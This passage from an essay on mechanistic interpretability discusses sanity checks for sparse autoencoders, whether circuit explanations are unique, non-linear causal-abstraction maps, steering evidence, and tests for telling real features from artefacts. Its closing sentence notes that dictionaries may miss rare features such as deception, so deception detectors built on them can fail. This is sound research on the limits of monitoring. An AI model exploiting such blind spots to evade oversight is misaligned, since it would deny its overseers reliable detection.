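Researchers can also randomise the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this using dictionaries of 73,728 entries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, they also trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at or above 0.8.

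The soft-frozen dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. Their explained variance was 0.79, against 0.85 for ordinary ones. Descriptions of their features scored 0.87 for predicting the features' activity, against 0.90. The soft-frozen dictionaries did slightly better on a test of editing facts, with 0.73 against 0.72.

These figures sound devastating, but a soft-frozen direction is less random than it looks. Let r be its random starting direction and t any direction at right angles to r, both of length 1. Then

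v = 0.8·r + 0.6·t

also has length 1. Its similarity to r is 0.8, so it stays within the limit, but its similarity to t is 0.6. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's activations, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost anything, so t could be a real feature. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore learn a good deal about the network.

Dictionaries with completely fixed directions provide a cleaner test, and the ordinary dictionaries did outperform them. The fixed dictionaries had an explained variance of 0.58 and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. They matched the ordinary dictionaries only on a test that uses the single best entry for a given topic, such as sentiment or programming language. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of entries, some will fit any topic by chance.

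They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were active thousands of times more often than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

An autoencoder can miss nine-tenths of the features and still reconstruct the data well if it learns the most common ones, because these account for most of the activity. Korznikov and colleagues drew the features' probabilities from a range between 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻¹·², spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9% of features therefore cover the top 0.39 of the 4.3 powers of ten, and account for about 1 − 10⁻⁰·³⁹, or 59%, of all the activity.

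When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, so frequency isn't the whole explanation.

This experiment weakens the no-miracles argument, at least when success means good reconstruction. The features certainly existed in the artificial data, but most of the autoencoders failed to find them, so the result isn't evidence that language models lack features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the whole approach.

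### Several circuits for one network

The question of uniqueness applies to circuits as well as dictionaries. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

The researchers tried two strategies, and both gave too many answers. In the first, they listed all the sub-networks that computed XOR on their own, then looked for ways to read the units as logic gates. Many sub-networks computed XOR without error, and each had several valid readings. In the second, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for units that matched its variables under intervention. They tested only two algorithms this way and found perfect matches for both, each in more than one place.

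Some of this could be real duplication in the network. The following network combines the original toy network and its rival:

y = ½(h1 − 2·h2) + ½(k1 + k2)

If we count any output above 0.25 as 1, the combined network computes XOR. It still does if we remove either the k units or the h units, because the outputs for the four rows are then 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A search would find two perfect circuits, which Méloux and colleagues would call incompatible explanations because they answer the same question with different algorithms. But the network contains both circuits, so either explanation would be wrong only if it claimed to describe the whole network.

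Duplication can't explain why a single circuit has several readings. Some of these readings may be harmless. In the original toy network, one can read a positive h1 as "yes" to "Is any input on?" or as "no" to "Are both inputs off?", and a structural realist would treat these as one description. But two readings that assign different jobs to the same units and aren't translations of each other can't both be right about how the network works. Such readings are a problem for the structural realist too, because intervention was supposed to decide between them.

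Networks this small may be a poor guide to large ones. Accidental matches are easier to find in a language model because it has far more parts, but researchers can also rule out more of them by testing the model on far more inputs. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. They suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that support prediction and control, adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence.

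### Maps that can find any algorithm

When researchers test for causal abstraction, they usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, one can map any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs, so that the two match perfectly under intervention.

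Two of the assumptions matter most. The first is input-injectivity, which means that different inputs never produce the same activations in a hidden layer. The activations therefore keep all the information in the input, and a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them. The second is output-surjectivity, which means that every possible output can result from some state of the hidden layer. So whatever output the algorithm gives after an intervention, some hidden state makes the network give the same output.

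The original toy network isn't input-injective, because h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 for both (0,1) and (1,0). This is why no map could make it fit the model "only the first or only the second" earlier. But suppose we change one weight slightly, so that

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 1.01·x2)

and count any output above 0.5 as 1. The network still computes XOR in the same way, but h1 is now 1 for (1,0) and 1.01 for (0,1). A flexible map can treat the difference of 0.01 as a record of which input was on. If somebody intervenes to set "only the first" and "only the second" both to 1, the model gives an output of 1. The map can match this with any unused hidden state that gives the same output, such as h1 = 3 and h2 = 1. The altered network now passes as an implementation of "only the first or only the second", although nothing in it makes use of the 0.01.

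Language models probably almost always satisfy the first assumption, since two different prompts hardly ever produce exactly the same activations. Sutter and colleagues confirmed that the problem arises in practice. In one task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their non-linear maps matched an algorithm for this task to randomly initialised language models with 100% accuracy under intervention, even though those models couldn't do the task. They also got over 80% accuracy with random networks on the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike.

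This problem is more serious for structural realism than for the other positions. Structural realists can respond to Newman's objection by counting only causal structure, but Sutter and colleagues show that they must also restrict the map. An entity realist who changes a particular activation and observes the effect doesn't depend on a complicated map.

The proof doesn't apply if researchers use only linear maps, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always do so. More promisingly, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. If a simple map works for a trained network but only a very complicated one works for a random network, the simple map probably reflects something the trained network learned. But nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a map may be.

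### Steering as evidence

The best evidence that individual features are real comes from changing them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use Anthropic's 2024 study of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence. The feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF" and to pictures. It activated most strongly only when the bridge was present, which is evidence that it does not represent bridges or landmarks in general.

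The range of these inputs partly addresses the worry about random networks. Features in Heap and colleagues' randomised models were mostly tied to one or a few words. But an English description, a Japanese description and a photograph have no word in common, so the network must have learned to connect them.

In the steering experiment, the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits".

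The first half of that conclusion seems right, but the second is harder to establish from this experiment, because the feature never reaches ten times its maximum on its own. The experiment shows how later layers respond to an extreme value. To show that Claude uses the feature when it answers an ordinary question about San Francisco, researchers would have to remove the feature when it is active at its normal strength and see whether the answer gets worse.

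Korznikov and colleagues' editing test gives another reason for caution. The test tries to make a model treat Paris as if it were in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. Researchers train a mask to choose which of the dictionary's values for "Tokyo" to copy into the model's processing of text about Paris. Dictionaries with random directions scored around 0.6 on this test. A trained mask can evidently produce many of the desired effects if it has enough directions to choose from, even when none of them is a feature of the network.

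The Golden Gate Bridge case is stronger in this respect, because the researchers had identified the feature by what activated it, rather than by searching for a combination that would produce the right behaviour. An entity realist should put most weight on experiments like this, in which researchers predict the effect of changing one named feature before they change it. Even many successes would support realism only about the features tested. They wouldn't show that the dictionary is complete, as a full realist believes it is.

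### Telling discovery from invention

Suppose two dictionaries trained on the same network each contain a feature with no counterpart in the other. The two features could be two real parts, two descriptions of one part, or artefacts of the method. A few experiments would help distinguish these possibilities.

A researcher could predict what removing each feature, A or B, will do, then remove it at its normal strength on new prompts where it is active. They would also remove random directions of the same size for comparison. If A and B have different effects and both predictions are right, both features are probably real. If their effects are the same, and a simple map turns the features around A into the features around B, they probably describe one part in two ways. If neither does better than a random direction, nobody has grounds for saying the network uses them.

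Training the same kind of dictionary on a randomised copy of the network would show whether equally convincing features appear there. If they do, features A and B may reflect the text rather than what the network learned.

The last check is to run the method on a network whose mechanism is known because someone set its weights by hand. This is a better test than artificial activations, which have features but no network that uses them. Researchers need to decide beforehand what counts as success, because the same result can be judged differently. If a sparse autoencoder produced an XOR feature for the toy network, someone who wanted the steps of the program would call that a failure, whereas a structural realist might accept it as an exact translation.

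Rare features are the hardest to test in any of these ways, because few prompts show their effects. They also seem to be the ones that dictionaries miss. In Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic data, all four types of autoencoder recovered almost exclusively the most common features. If a language model seldom deceives anyone, a feature for deception would probably be rare, so engineers who use a dictionary to detect deception can't assume that it contains that feature.
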